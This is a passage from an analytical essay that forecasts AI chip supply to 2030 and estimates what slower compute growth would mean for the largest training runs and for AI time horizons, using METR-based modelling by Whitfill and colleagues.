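|---|---|---|---|
| Last year at 2.5× | 100 | 167 | 2.5× |
| First year at 1.5× | 150 | 317 | 1.9× |
| Second year | 225 | 542 | 1.7× |
| Third year | 338 | 879 | 1.6× |

A forecaster who watches only the stock of chips would see a modest slowdown in the first year, even though growth in chip production had already fallen sharply.

These calculations don't subtract chips that owners retire. Retirements make little difference by 2030, because all the chips sold by the end of 2025 total only 20 million H100-equivalents, about 2% of the 2030 stock in the first case. Owners also have reason to keep old chips while supply is short. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to buy and run over five years, and he reports that AI labs signed two- to three-year deals in 2026 at up to $2.40 an hour for chips that were already about two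 years old.

### From the stock to the largest training run

The next example estimates the largest training run in the first case, assuming that 80% of the chips sold are in operation. The leading lab's share of the operating total grows from 15% to 40%, which matches Epoch AI's scenario in which the top two labs together reach about 80%. The lab uses a fifth of its compute for a single 100-day run, at a fifth of the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

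| End of year | Lab's share | Chips in the run (H100-equivalents) | Operations in the run | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15% | 1.3 million | 4 × 10²⁷ | |
| 2027 | 25% | 4.9 million | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.9× |
| 2028 | 35% | 15 million | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2.9× |
| 2029 | 40% | 32 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.2× |
| 2030 | 40% | 56 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.7× |

By 2030 the lab's share of the total stock of AI compute has stopped rising, so the compute used in its training run grows only as fast as the stock. That growth rate falls by more than half in three years, even though chipmakers have built all the capacity they announced.

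Labs can increase their share of compute without waiting for new chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A lab that gains compute may not be able to use it for training. Patel calculates that if Anthropic added $60 billion in revenue over ten months, it would need about four more gigawatts just to serve the added demand. If serving customers takes a growing share of a lab's compute, its largest training run will grow more slowly than in the table. The chips used in a training run also have to work together. The largest known data center has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so even the 2026 run in the table would need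 a larger data center or more than one.

Longer training runs can make up the difference only temporarily. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not economically worthwhile, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If training compute grows 5× a year and run length accounts for 1.4× of that, growth would fall to about 3.6× a year once runs stopped getting longer.

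The first case is very hard to reconcile with past growth in training compute. At 4× a year, the largest training run would grow 256-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, but the stock of compute grows only about 17-fold. Even a lab with 40% of the world's compute would have to use all of it for one run and lengthen the run from 100 days to about 116. Growth of 5× a year would require a run of more than nine months, also on all of the lab's chips. Better use of each chip could help, but it would have to improve a lot to maintain either rate.

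### Why supply is slow to rise but also slow to fall

Chipmakers respond to a slump mostly by cutting investment, which reduces output only once the canceled fabs would have opened. In the third case, most of that reduction comes in 2030, about two years after the slump begins.

A finished fab is worth running whenever the price of its wafers covers the cost of running it. The hypothetical foundry described earlier earns $9.5 billion a year at 95% utilization and spends $2.45 billion on staff, maintenance, power and materials. Closing would save only that $2.45 billion, so the foundry would do better to stay open even if wafer prices fell by 70%, as long as it could still fill its lines.

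Chip designers can cut prices too. Nvidia's sales of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October cost it about $29 billion to supply, so it could halve its prices and still cover that cost. If AI companies spent 40% less on chips and chip prices also fell by 40%, they would get as many chips as before. Most of the $1.40 an hour that Patel estimates for an H100 is the cost of buying and installing it, so a data center owner with idle chips would rent them out for much less. A lab that still had money after a crash could therefore get more compute for each dollar.

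Past slumps are mixed evidence for this floor under supply. DRAM makers kept producing in 2007 at prices close to their cash costs. But TSMC's lines emptied in 2001 because its customers were using up their stocks of custom chips and had little use for more wafers, even at a lower price. A similar pause by buyers of AI accelerators could leave fabs half empty.

AI companies were short of compute in 2026, which makes it more likely that some would buy more if prices fell. Even if flow fell by half in 2028, the stock would grow by about 29% that year.

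### What slower growth would do to AI capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Time horizons at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

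In their model, a lab uses some of its compute to train models and some for experiments that lead to better algorithms. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A slowdown in compute therefore has two effects. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does algorithmic efficiency, because researchers can run fewer experiments. In the long run,

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

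In this equation:

- Growth means the rate of change of a quantity's logarithm.
- γ is the percentage rise in time horizon that follows a 1% rise in training compute.
- λ measures how much more progress a lab makes by using more compute for experiments.
- β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

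To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families and the gains show signs of leveling off for the largest models.

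They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. Under that forecast, an AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them remains to be made when the slowdown begins.

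The same method gives a rough idea of what the three supply cases would mean. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3× a year. Suppose the leading lab's share of world compute rises from 15% to 40% in every case, and the lab always uses the same fraction of its compute for research and training.

| Case | How far time horizon is behind its past trend at the end of 2030 |
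|---|---|
| Faster building | About 7 months |
| As announced | About 10 months |
| Slump in 2028 | About 12 months |
| As announced, but the lab's share stays at 15% | About 20 months |

The first three cases differ only slightly because chipmakers have so little time to change supply before 2030. The differences would grow afterward. If compute kept growing at the 1.7× a year that the announced case reaches in 2030, time horizon would double about every 15 months instead of every seven.

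These delays depend on the assumption that compute, not researchers' time, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. AI is already doing more of the research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. If those agents can find better algorithms with few experiments, a chip shortage will delay progress by less than the model predicts. But researchers will need even more compute if the agents mostly produce more ideas that need testing.
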